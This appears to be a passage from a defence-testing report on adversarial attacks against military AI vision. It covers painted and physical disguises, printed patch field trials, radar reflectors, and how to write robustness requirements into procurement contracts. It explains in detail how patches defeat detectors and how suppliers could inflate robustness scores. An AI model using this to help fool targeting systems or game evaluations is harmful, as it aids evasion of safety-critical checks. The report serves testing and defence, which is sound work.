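By 2026 the disguises had spread to road vehicles. In June, *Zebra Trucks* (Chapple, 2026) described Russian military vehicles painted with vivid stripes, which experts think are meant to confuse the AI on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told Chapple that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the images the AI learned from, and that it may work better than many people realise. He expects any particular pattern to work only for a short time. In November, *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reported mannequins in trenches, which AI systems could mistake for soldiers and waste ammunition on.

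Many other deceptions provide little evidence about machine vision. According to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (December 2026), Russian troops place conspicuous dummy launchers near well-hidden real ones, but the dummies may be intended for human drone operators. A net over a gun may be there to catch drones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk because Russian forces were listening, a deception that involved no images.

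All of the visual disguises are very large perturbations when measured in L-infinity or L2. If tyres cover 2,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 colour image of a bomber and darken every value there by half the brightness range, the change is 0.5 in L-infinity, about 32 times the customary ImageNet budget of 4/255. In L2 it is about 39, or 13 times the customary 3.0. The change looks small only in L0, because it alters just 4% of the values.

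| Disguise | As a perturbation | What the attacker needed | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on bombers | Large and visible, on the aircraft only | Old tyres, and time while the aircraft is parked | A US official says it hampers many vision models |
| Painted silhouettes | Large, on bare ground; adds a false target | Paint, and a rough idea that seekers match shapes | No public result |
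| Striped trucks | Large, over the whole vehicle | Paint, and a break from driving | Experts think it can work, briefly |
| Mannequins | Adds a false target | Dummies, clothing and a trench | No public result |

A perturbation budget hardly applies to a mannequin or any other decoy, because a decoy is a new object. The attackers were limited by materials, time and the need to keep using the equipment. They had to know roughly what kind of sensor was coming, but nothing in the reports suggests that they had the enemy's model or could query it.

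### Does "not observed" mean "not a threat"?

DARPA launched SABER partly because nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on military AI in operational settings. Calculated attacks could be missing from the public record for several reasons, so neither this gap nor the phishing study shows that a buyer can ignore them.

An army with a pattern that reliably hid its tanks from drones would have good reason to keep it secret, and so would the army whose drones it fooled. Moore called the tyres an "unclassified example", which suggests that classified ones exist.

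There have also been few suitable targets. An army has little reason to design a pattern against machine vision until an enemy fields weapons that depend on it. The tyres appeared at around the time Ukraine acquired missiles with imaging seekers, and the stripes appeared after it had drones with AI guidance. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that armies respond to the sensors they face. The lack of attacks on a weapon that isn't yet in service is therefore weak evidence about whether it will be attacked later.

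A successful attack may look like an ordinary failure. If a drone flies past a striped truck, its operators may blame the light, the range or a bad model. Even a photograph of the truck wouldn't show whether a soldier or an optimisation program had chosen the stripes. A munition that strikes a decoy usually destroys its own camera. On a conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples, because nobody can otherwise rule out that attackers already use them.

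Finally, an army might hold back an effective pattern. If the enemy can retrain its model after seeing the pattern, the first use is the most valuable, so a commander would save it for an important operation. Cheap methods that lose little effectiveness when the enemy learns of them should appear every day.

The public record is a good guide to what enemies do routinely but not to the worst they could do. None of this is evidence that calculated attacks are happening. Even in phishing, which is better documented than war and has analysts who examine thousands of suspicious pages, researchers could not settle whether such attacks were happening.

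### Will simple deception stay cheaper?

The best argument against worrying about calculated attacks is that simpler ones cost less. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will not use a sophisticated method if a simple one achieves the same goal. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expense of adversarial examples is in engineering a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not in the optimisation. Tyres need no engineering, and if the enemy adapts to them, something else can go on the wings the next day. Moore made the same point about the defender. If retraining a model takes six months and changing the disguise takes one night, the attacker stays ahead without any mathematics.

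However, simple deception may get harder. In August 2024 General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 alone would fool nobody, because advanced algorithms would dismiss it immediately. According to The War Zone, he said decoys now need to imitate a real aircraft's signature and pattern of activity. Raff and colleagues expect a similar change in business. They think that once a company has closed the easier routes, adversarial attacks will eventually take the least effort.

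The distinction between simple and calculated attacks is also less sharp than this debate implies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, which is much like a gradient attack except that the gradient attack chooses its changes better. An army could do this by painting a different pattern on each of 20 trucks, filming them from its own drones, running the film through several public detectors and using the pattern they miss most often. This would take a few days and would not require a captured weapon, and the chosen pattern would cost about the same to paint as any other.

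A tester can imitate both kinds of attacker at modest expense, first by using tyres, stripes and dummies as they appear in the field, and then by searching for the most damaging version of each. A system that fails the first test has a problem that an enemy could exploit now. If it fails only the second, the danger depends on whether an enemy would bother to search, and there is almost no public evidence about that.

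## Stating the budget in physical terms

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that an attacker places in a scene to make a model fail. The usual norm budgets don't suit patches, which are limited in area but can have any contrast. If a patch covers 1% of a 224 by 224 colour image, the attacker may change each of about 1,500 values by the full brightness range, which is 64 times the L-infinity budget of 4/255. The L2 size of the change can reach about 39, against a usual limit of 3.0. An L-infinity budget that allowed the patch would have to be 1, which would also allow the attacker to replace the whole picture.

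A tester who wants to include patches therefore has to limit the attacker in other ways. Some limits restrict what the enemy may do, such as how much of a vehicle it may cover and how long the crew may spend covering it. Others are conditions that depend on the weapon and its mission, such as range and viewing angle.

| Quantity | How to state it |
|---|---|
| Area covered | Square metres, and the share of the vehicle's visible surface |
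| Contrast | The range of colours measured on the finished material, in the light of the test |
| Material | Paper, cloth, paint or metal, and which sensors it affects |
| Placement | On the vehicle, beside it or elsewhere in the scene |
| Time to install | People and minutes, and whether the vehicle has to stop |
| Range | Metres, and the number of pixels across the target |
| Viewing angle | Degrees from straight down, and the direction around the vehicle |
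| Sensor type | Wavelengths, resolution, frame rate and any processing before the model |

Contrast needs measuring because printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than requested. They compared patches limited to the measured colours with patches that used an idealised set. The printable patches had a higher average attack success rate against one model (78% versus 66%) but a lower one against another (43% versus 55%). Testers therefore can't assume that printing only weakens an attack.

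The budget should also state how many views one pattern has to work from. AutoAttack calculates a new change for every image, but a painted truck carries the same pattern in every frame. In Shrestha and colleagues' test on 24 simulated aerial images, printable patches designed separately for each image succeeded on all 24, while a single printable patch designed for many vehicles and views succeeded on 42%.

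### From metres to pixels

The number of pixels a patch covers depends on how much ground each pixel covers. A patch one metre square covers 400 pixels at 5 cm per pixel and about 11 at 30 cm per pixel.

For a camera looking straight down, the width of a patch in the image is:

pixels across = patch width × focal length in pixels / height

The simulated camera used by Shrestha and colleagues has a focal length of 711 pixels, so a two-metre patch appears about 36 pixels wide from a height of 40 m and 24 pixels wide from 60 m. Doubling the focal length would give the same widths at twice the height. The altitude at which a patch stops working therefore applies only to the camera tested, and a reader needs the patch's width in pixels to apply the result to another camera.

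Viewing angle also affects how many pixels a patch covers. If a drone stays at the same height but views a flat patch from 60 degrees off vertical, it is twice as far away and the patch looks half as deep. A patch that covered 400 pixels from directly above then covers about 50.

### RAND's drone test

Zhang and colleagues at RAND, who ran the experiment on attackers' knowledge, also tested printed patches outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the test in more detail. The team trained three detectors, one each on satellite images, aircraft images and drone pictures of a Humvee. They designed patches with full knowledge of each detector, printed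 them at up to four feet (1.2 m) square, and put them on the Jeep or on the ground along its route.

The patches first had to work digitally, and when pasted into images like those each detector had trained on, they cut mean average precision to nearly zero. On the Humvee detector, the larger patch cut it from 0.71 to 0.02. But average recall, which roughly measures the share of real vehicles a detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, because the detector still found the Humvee while also drawing false boxes. On the detector trained on aircraft images, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01, though a random pattern of the same size also cut it, to 0.38.

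Zhang and colleagues report that in the outdoor test the patches disturbed the detectors at about 100 feet (30 m), for example by making them treat the Jeep as two objects, and that the effect disappeared above that height. Hartnett and colleagues, however, could not find "a single frame" in which the patches worked as intended. The two groups seem to apply different standards to the same footage, because splitting the Jeep into two boxes is a disturbance but not the burst of false boxes that the patches produced digitally. Neither group reports an outdoor attack success rate.

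Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patches failed because of their scale. The printed patches still caused false boxes when the team photographed them close up with a phone, and a patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked. But shrinking a patch or its background image to 89.5% of its size removed the effect. One patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covers 30 cm, so it represented a square 48 m wide. The printed version was 1.2 m wide, one-fortieth of that.

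Zhang and colleagues infer that an enemy would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields, which would be practical only for targets that rarely move. They add that an enemy is unlikely to keep repainting something that large if the other side can spot it within days. Covering even the 48 m square would take about 1,550 of the four-foot sheets.

The evidence that these patches failed is much stronger than the inference about size. The team printed nothing larger than four feet, so nobody knows whether a patch the size of a football field would have worked. Only one of the patches was designed to tolerate changes in scale, and it did no better. The attack also tended to create false boxes on the patch, and Hartnett and colleagues point out that an enemy who wanted to hide the Jeep would not put such a patch on it. The test is therefore weak evidence about patches designed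 to hide the vehicle that carries them.

### RAND's radar simulation

Zhang and colleagues also simulated an attack on synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes as the sensor moves. Paint and printed colours have little effect on the image, so the attacker's budget is an amount of metal. The simulation used a corner reflector, a metal shape that sends radar pulses back towards their source and appears as a bright spot. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 square metres.

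They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, then added simulated reflections to the images.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors placed at random in the scene | 57% |
| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

The result depended on where the reflectors were placed, since the same reflectors had no effect when scattered at random. A budget that stated only their number and size would have allowed either result.

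Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide, because the defender can retrain its detector and the bright spots attract attention. The retrained detector did recover almost completely, but it was tested against the same tactic it had been retrained on. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a whole scene. As with the tyres on Russian bombers, a buyer should also compare how long the enemy needs to install the reflectors with how long the buyer needs to retrain the detector.

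### Later tests from the air

The most direct evidence against RAND's conclusion comes from an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patches on or around real cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and from a drone at 60 m. They designed the patches to lower the detector's confidence that a car was there. They used either a roof patch measuring 1.19 by 0.84 m, about one square metre, or three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 by 0.2 m.

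| Height | Patch | Cars and conditions | Average confidence, as a share of the score without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40 m | Roof | Two cars, parked and moving, in sun and shade | 20% to 34% |
| About 40 m | Strips | Two parked cars in sun | 43% and 75% |
| About 60 m | Roof | Three parked cars, two in sun and one in shade | 21%, 51% and 75% |

These figures measure how much of its detection confidence a patched car keeps, not how often the attack succeeds. A car that scores 0.9 without a patch and keeps 75% of its confidence still averages about 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would probably still report it in most frames. At 21%, the average would be about 0.19 and the detector would usually miss the car. Du and colleagues also define a normalised detection rate, the share of frames in which the detector finds a car with the patch divided by the same share without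 it. One minus this rate is much closer to an attack success rate per frame.

The test favoured the attacker because the team designed each patch with full knowledge of the detector and with images from the same street or car park where they later tested it. They also printed only the optimised patches. In their digital tests, random patterns lowered the detector's confidence by 22% to 51%, so some of the outdoor effect might come from covering a roof with anything. Even so, patches of about a square metre had a large effect on some cars at 40 m and 60 m, which is hard to reconcile with a need for patches the size of football fields.

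Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and all 11 values match the 2021 table. They also describe patches of the same dimensions, the same two heights, and cars in sun and shade, parked and moving. The two papers should therefore count as one field test.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the detector's mean average precision was 56% on unaltered images. It fell to 6% with the roof patch, 7% with strips around the car, and 11% with strips on two sides only. With random patterns in the same three positions, it was 20%, 27% and 40%. In both papers, the surrounding strips lowered confidence more than the roof patch in digital tests, but the roof patch usually worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb strips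 on the ground more than a patch that moves with the car. A buyer who relied on the digital ranking would have prepared for the placement that was usually less effective outdoors.

The newest test comes from Shrestha and colleagues, who published in September 2026. They printed their patch, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and photographed each vehicle with and without it. They adjusted the distances so that the models filled as many pixels as real vehicles would from the air. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated heights, the attack never succeeded. After n failures in n trials, the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is:

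1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 21 trials the upper limit is 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%, so the test can't show whether printing weakened the patch. The limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. With seven independent trials, it would be about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

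Their simulation supports RAND more strongly. Against four detectors, the patch succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary printed design of the same size. Success rates were much higher against some segmentation models, which label every pixel in an image instead of drawing boxes, but they fell quickly as height increased.

The later work supports RAND's finding that a patch's effectiveness depends heavily on scale. It also weakens the claim that a moving vehicle can't carry a useful patch, though the evidence for this is thin because it rests on three cars and a detector the attacker knew completely.

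### Tests at ground level

Other recent tests used distances more relevant to a robot or a driverless car than to a drone. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, a 2026 paper, ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle and found its patch most effective at 1 to 1.5 m. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, because even 20 successes are consistent with a true rate of about 86%.

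Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian from a car approaching at about 7 km/h from 20 m away. With blank paper as the baseline, the detector identified a person with more than 90% confidence, but it failed completely when the pedestrian held the patch.

A physical budget also has to name every sensor in the system. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues described existing attacks as limited to one type of sensor and argued that combining sensors would defeat most attacks, since a printed patch over a target would not fool a radar. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) has since reported successful attacks on detectors that combine visible and thermal images, from all round the wearer and at 2.5 to 20 m. Some earlier clothing had worked only from 3 to 6 m and within 30 degrees of the front. Visible and thermal cameras both form images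 from the same viewpoint, though, and a radar may be much harder to fool with the same garment.

### Plotting success against a physical quantity

A tester can plot attack success rate against range, much as a robustness curve plots accuracy against epsilon:

1. Choose one quantity, such as height, and hold the others as steady as possible.
2. At each height, run the system on the bare vehicle, on the vehicle with an ordinary pattern of the same size, and on the vehicle with the adversarial patch.
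3. Leave out the cases in which the system misses the bare vehicle. If it misses the vehicle every time at some height, leave a gap in the curve, because the attack had nothing to defeat there.
4. Plot the success rates of the adversarial patch and the ordinary pattern, with the number of cases at each point.

Shrestha and colleagues give such figures for a two-metre patch, always viewed from nearly straight above, against a small segmentation model that the attacker knew completely. The pixel widths follow from the focal length of their simulated camera.

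| Height | Width of the patch in the image | Cases | Attack successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 47 to 75 pixels | 68 | 47 | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 m | 36 to 47 pixels | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| 40 to 50 m | 28 to 36 pixels | 60 | 4 | 6.7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 23 to 28 pixels | 55 | 2 | 3.6% |

The ordinary pattern almost never fooled this model at any height, so the curve shows the effect of the adversarial design. The cases are repeated views of only three vehicles, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop from 69% to 4% is too large for that alone to explain. Viewing angle had a similar effect. Across all heights, the rate fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

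A true robustness curve can't rise as epsilon or the permitted area grows, because an enemy allowed two square metres can always use one. The success rate can rise and fall again as range or angle changes, so a tester can't interpolate as safely between widely spaced points.

The system's performance without an attack also changes along the curve. In *ComplicitSplat* (2025), which tests vehicle camouflage on digital 3D models, detectors' average precision on the uncamouflaged car varied between 0.22 and 0.44 at heights from 12 to 30 m. The camouflage lowered it by 0.19 to 0.30, with no steady trend with height. A reader who saw only the scores under attack could easily mistake a height where the detectors were already weak for one where the camouflage was strong.

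Averaging over the curve can hide the most important result. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares several camouflage patterns in simulation as the camera rises from level with the vehicle to 60 degrees above it. With an earlier pattern called FCA, the detector's average precision was 93.4% at the lowest angle, 3.3% at the highest, and 52.6% averaged over all angles. The pattern is almost useless against a camera level with the vehicle and very effective against one looking down steeply, although at 60 degrees the detector's average precision was only 45.3% even on the unpainted vehicle.

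A full grid of conditions soon requires thousands of trials. Distances every 2.5 m up to 20 m and angles every 18 degrees around the target make 160 combinations, and 20 trials at each would take 3,200 trials for one patch in one kind of light. A tester could run the whole grid in simulation and use field trials for a few points, including the one where the simulated attack does best. If the field results disagree with the simulation at those points, the rest of the simulated results are doubtful too.

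### From frames to missions

Most of these rates are for single images, but a drone watches a vehicle for many frames. Zhang and colleagues consider a hypothetical attack that fools the detector in 99% of frames, and they assume that errors in different frames are independent. The detector would then find the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. At ten frames a second, it would find the vehicle once every ten seconds on average.

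If an attack succeeds in a share s of frames and the frames are independent, the chance of staying hidden for n frames is:

sⁿ

The repeated-attempts formula applies here with the roles reversed, since every frame gives the detector another chance. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second is 300 frames. If an attack has a 99% chance of succeeding on each frame and the frames are independent, its chance of succeeding on all of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the attack succeeds or fails on all the frames together, the chance is 99%. Real video falls somewhere between, and can be roughly described by how many independent looks its frames give the detector.

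| Independent looks in ten seconds | Chance of staying hidden at 99% per look | At 90% per look |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 37% | Almost zero |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% |

Successive frames of the same vehicle look nearly alike, so treating them as independent is a poor assumption. Du and colleagues found that, from 60 m, detection confidence averaged over many frames fell to 21% of its original level for one car and 75% for another, which suggests that an attack tends to keep working on some cars and keep failing on others. In the printed test by Shrestha and colleagues, the patch had almost no effect on confidence from six camera positions and a clear effect from the seventh. A vehicle that stays hidden for the first second is therefore more likely to stay hidden for the next than the calculation that assumes independence implies.

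Clustering also reduces a test's effective sample size. Du and colleagues collected more than 7,000 frames, but these covered only 11 combinations of car, patch and conditions. Reporting 7,000 cases would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. It would be more accurate to count each pass, in which a drone approaches or circles the vehicle once, as one case.

Whether one detection is enough depends on the rest of the system. Zhang and colleagues think a clever program could track the vehicle from one detection every 3.3 seconds. At 36 km/h, the vehicle would move about 33 m between detections, so tracking seems workable on an empty road and much harder in traffic. Many systems might instead ignore isolated detections to avoid false alarms. Suppose a system needs three detections within five frames. If each frame independently has a 1% chance of detection, the chance of meeting that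 rule in any given five frames is about one in 100,000. A vehicle with a 5% chance of staying hidden for ten seconds when one detection is enough would then have a chance above 99%. A tester therefore has to count what the whole system reports, using the rule it will use in service.

Cao and colleagues come close to a mission measure by reporting how long the pedestrian stays undetected, but that duration depends on the car's speed. Their car took about ten seconds, or roughly 300 frames, to cover 20 m. At 70 km/h it would have taken one second. A tester should also report the distance at which the system first detects the target, which shows whether there was still room to react.

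A mission usually passes through several ranges, so the whole curve matters. Suppose a drone descends from 60 m to 20 m over a vehicle, and the rates measured by Shrestha and colleagues apply. The patch succeeds 69.1% of the time at the lowest heights but only 3.6% of the time above 50 m. If the drone is watching from the start and one detection is enough, the vehicle's chance of staying hidden for the whole descent is at most 3.6%, whether or not the frames are independent. If the weapon has to find the vehicle again just before impact, an enemy could still benefit from the 69.1% success rate at low heights.

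## Writing a robustness requirement into a contract

A tester can measure how attack success varies with range, patch size or epsilon only if the contract provides the money and access. US defence manuals require testing against attacks on AI but let each programme set the limits on the attacker, so a buyer who wants particular limits has to write them into the contract.

### What official guidance requires

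The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live fire testing examines how lethal a system is and how well it survives enemy action. It must include evasion, which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system or make it give inaccurate results. This definition covers both an 8/255 edit to a stored image and a tyre placed on a bomber's wing. The manual also lists robustness against adversarial inputs alongside accuracy, precision and recall as a measure of a model, but it sets no perturbation budget, attacker access level or query limit. Each programme's test strategy must explain how it will derive any measures beyond the standard ones.

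Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect in February. For AI, it tells testers to consider poisoned training data, altered analytics and model extraction. Its rules on planning, contracts and reporting set no perturbation budget either, but several are useful to a contract writer. Requirements must be measurable and testable, and the testers must be independent of the developers. Tests must also account for the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. For a drone's camera, the most likely might be paint and branches, and the most dangerous might be a pattern the enemy calculated from a stolen model.

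Two Department of Defense guidebooks offer advice instead of rules. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends repeated testing with varied attacks. Its section on adversarial testing gives no numbers and warns that testers' assumptions about an adversary may not match real threats. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) separates the robustness of a model from the robustness of a system. Testers usually measure model robustness by comparing a model's outputs on normal and slightly changed inputs. A system is robust if it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission. A model's worst errors may occur in conditions that the system rarely meets or at the moments that decide the mission, and a score at a perturbation budget of 8/255 doesn't show which.

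Without common limits, each service chooses its own. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the services separately decide how many samples a robustness demonstration needs and which adversarial scenarios to include. One service's certification of a model therefore carries no presumptive weight with another. Courtney wants adversarial testing to be mandatory when testers examine the model itself, and argues that Manual 5000.101 doesn't require it there. That is correct, since the manual says only that testing at that stage "may include" performance under attack. But the gap is smaller than Courtney suggests, because the manual does require live fire testing to include evasion.

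The rules may soon change. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, included both manuals in July 2026 and showed no changes to 5000.101 since it took effect. But the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that as of March the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a new process for approving military requirements replaced the old one on 15 January 2026, so an old contract template may refer to a process that no longer exists. Courtney adds that Congress has ordered a department-wide framework with standards for model performance and testing procedures, but it isn't due until June 2027, so contracts signed before then need their own limits.

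Buyers of decision aids built on language models get less help, because Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command has already used the language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through Palantir's Maven Smart System.

### What a simple clause buys

Suppose a buyer writes this requirement:

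> The system must achieve at least 60% robust accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 under AutoAttack.

The clause requires the supplier to provide a classifier that still labels at least 60% of some set of images correctly after AutoAttack has changed each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels. It doesn't specify the images, their number or size, the list of labels, the software version or who runs the test. It also doesn't require the tested model to be the one in the delivered weapon. The minimum accuracy it implies without an attack is only 60%, because an attack can't raise accuracy. If the product is a detector, the clause is unclear because it doesn't define a failure.

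The clause does not cover patches, paint or decoys, or changes of 12/255. It also does not guarantee 60% for each type of vehicle, or for a whole mission in which the system sees the target hundreds of times. A buyer could easily misread it as a promise that an enemy will fail 60% of the time.

The 60% requirement may also be unachievable. The leading RobustBench models score below 60% on CIFAR-100 at this budget and on ImageNet at half this budget. If the buyer's system has to distinguish many kinds of vehicle in large photographs, every bidder who tests honestly may miss the requirement, and the contract would then go to a bidder who found an easier test.

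### Meeting the clause without a safer system

A supplier can produce a misleading score without cheating, because developers naturally improve whatever the contract rewards. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems gives the example of a chemical agent detector. If the contract rewards only a high chance of detecting an attack, training will push the detector towards false alarms, possibly until it is unusable. The guidebook advises testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and what incentives the contractor has.

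The easiest way for a supplier to raise its score is through the choice of test images. If 600 of 1,000 test images show trucks, a program that answers "truck" to everything has 60% robust accuracy at every epsilon in every norm. A buyer would notice that, but might not notice a favourable mix of easy and hard images. Suppose a contract requires 60% robust accuracy, and a classifier achieves 75% on close-range images and 35% on distant ones. With equal numbers of each it scores 55% and fails, but with 65% close-range images it scores 61% and passes.

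Leaving out refusals can also raise the score. If a classifier under attack gets 450 images right and 300 wrong, and answers "unknown" to 250, its robust accuracy is 45% with the refusals counted, or 60% if the supplier excludes them. Refusing may be the right behaviour for a weapon, but the clause has to specify how to count it.

The supplier can also change the input. Many classifiers convert brightness to a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 8/255 is four brightness levels instead of eight. Or the software can shrink each 224 by 224 image to 32 by 32 before classifying it. This leaves the attacker with about 3,000 useful values instead of 150,000, which probably makes the model easier to harden. Shrinking reduces test accuracy only slightly if vehicles fill the pictures, but in service a distant truck 20 pixels wide would shrink to about three.

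A supplier can also train at exactly 8/255, which may leave the model weak just above that budget. Or it can use a defence that makes AutoAttack overestimate robustness, for example by masking gradients. The dummy-label model was only 1.4 points short of satisfying the clause, yet it lost about half its robust accuracy under an attack designed for it.

### What 1,000 images can establish

The measured score also depends on which images happen to be in the test. If the true robust accuracy against this attack is p and the test uses n independent images, the standard error of the score is:

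√(p × (1 − p) / n)

A measured rate of 60% over 1,000 trials has a standard error of about 1.55 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is consistent with a true rate between about 57% and 63%.

If a clause requires only a measured accuracy of 60% on 1,000 images, a model whose true accuracy is 60% has about an even chance of passing, and a model at 58% has about one chance in ten. To show with 95% one-sided confidence that true accuracy is at least 60%, the classifier has to get about 626 of the 1,000 images right, or 62.6%. Requiring that score protects the buyer but moves the risk to the supplier, who needs a model well above 60% to be fairly sure of passing.

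| Images in the test | 95% margin around a measured 60% | Score needed to show at least 60% | True robust accuracy that gives a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.8 points | 66.0% | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 62.6% | about 64.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 60.8% | about 61.4% |

A supplier who may repeat the test can exploit the margin by reporting only a passing result. Under the simple clause, a model with a true figure of 58% has about a 40% chance of reaching 60% on at least one of five different sets of 1,000 images.

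These figures assume independent images, but frames from one flight resemble each other. If a test has n frames in passes of m frames each, and r is the correlation between results within a pass, the frames are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 50 passes of 20 frames and r = 0.5, the 1,000 frames give about as much information as 95 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from three points to ten. Small classes also have wide margins. If only 50 of the images show missile launchers, the margin for launchers is about 14 points even if all the images are independent.

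The margin of error accounts only for the choice of images, not for attacks that nobody tried. For the first defended classifier that Yu and colleagues attacked, testing 10,000 images instead of 1,000 would have narrowed the margin around the AutoAttack score to about a point, but it would not have reduced the 30-point gap between that score and the result of their longest attack.

### Rewriting the clause

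Suppose the system is a drone that searches for vehicles. The numbers below are placeholders that the buyer would replace based on early test results and intelligence about the enemy.

#### 1. Replace the wrong label with a mission failure

> A pass counts as a failure if the drone has not reported the target vehicle by the time it is 500 metres away. The drone must report at most one false vehicle per flight hour. The tester uses the confidence threshold and reporting rule of the fielded software.

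Without the second sentence, a supplier could meet the requirement by reporting vehicles everywhere. The buyer has to choose both limits because, as the AI-enabled systems guidebook points out, developers generally can't determine on their own how much error a mission can tolerate.

#### 2. Replace the single point with a curve

> The tester reports results at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and the supplier states the epsilon it used in training.

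Four pass marks in each of three norms would make 12 tests. A system with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all 12 only 28% of the time if the results were independent. Results on the same images are closely related, so the real chance is higher, but nobody can calculate it in advance. It is simpler to set a pass mark for the mission test and require the curves for information only.

#### 3. Add other norms and a physical budget

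> The tester also produces the curve for L1 and L2 perturbations. The tester applies all perturbations to the image as it leaves the camera, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In field trials, the attacker may cover up to two square metres of the vehicle with printed or painted material that two people can apply in 15 minutes.

The second sentence stops the supplier from rescaling the values or enlarging the images to weaken the attack. The third sentence describes something an enemy crew could do. Field trials then produce a second curve that plots mission failures against patch area or range.

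#### 4. Name the access levels and query limits

> The tester attacks the system with full access to its weights, with 100,000 queries that return only labels, and with no access to the model, and reports the three results separately. The pass mark applies to the result with full access to the weights.

A pass mark set at full access suits a drone that will regularly come down in enemy territory. For a system that never leaves a guarded building, the buyer might set the pass mark at the second level. The tester can't use the weights unless the contract provides them. Under Manual 5000.101, testers work with the programme manager on contract terms that give access to training data, architectures, trained parameters and training methods. Courtney warns that the government often buys AI on commercial licences, which can restrict its use to particular programmes or users. Access is therefore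 easier to negotiate before the award than after it.

#### 5. Specify the attacks, their versions and the computing effort

> The tester runs AutoAttack and at least two minimum-norm attacks. The tester records each library, version and setting, along with the number of passes through the model per image. An image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds. The tester may add any attack published up to 60 days before the test.

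Fixing the versions makes results comparable, but it also lets the supplier prepare for a known list. The last sentence keeps the list current, and the cut-off date gives the supplier a stable target for the final two months.

#### 6. Pay an independent team to attack this particular system

> A team that the buyer selects spends 30 working days designing attacks for this system, using its weights, its source code and the supplier's description of its defences.

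Suppliers can reasonably object that no one can price a test of unlimited ingenuity, so the clause fixes the amount of effort and leaves the method open. The result will still depend on how good the team is, so the buyer should ask for the team's record of breaking earlier defences. The Department of War manual on cyber testing has two rules worth copying. Test plans must define how freely the team may explore the system and adapt during the test, and testers may not leave out a component because they know it will fail.

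The contract also needs to specify what happens if the system fails the test. Under the same manual, contracts should cover the contractor's duty to fix exploitable weaknesses if the government rejects a system. A buyer could allow one repair period, then a second test with new images and some additional attack time, because the supplier will have fixed exactly the weaknesses the first team found.

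#### 7. Hold back the test data

> The buyer collects the test images, and the supplier never sees them. The tester reports results separately for each type of vehicle.

Manual 5000.101 already distinguishes a test set that developers and testers share from an independent one, which developers never receive and which has no images in common with the other sets. Even a hidden set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each score the supplier learns reveals something about its contents. The buyer should therefore keep some images unused until the final test.

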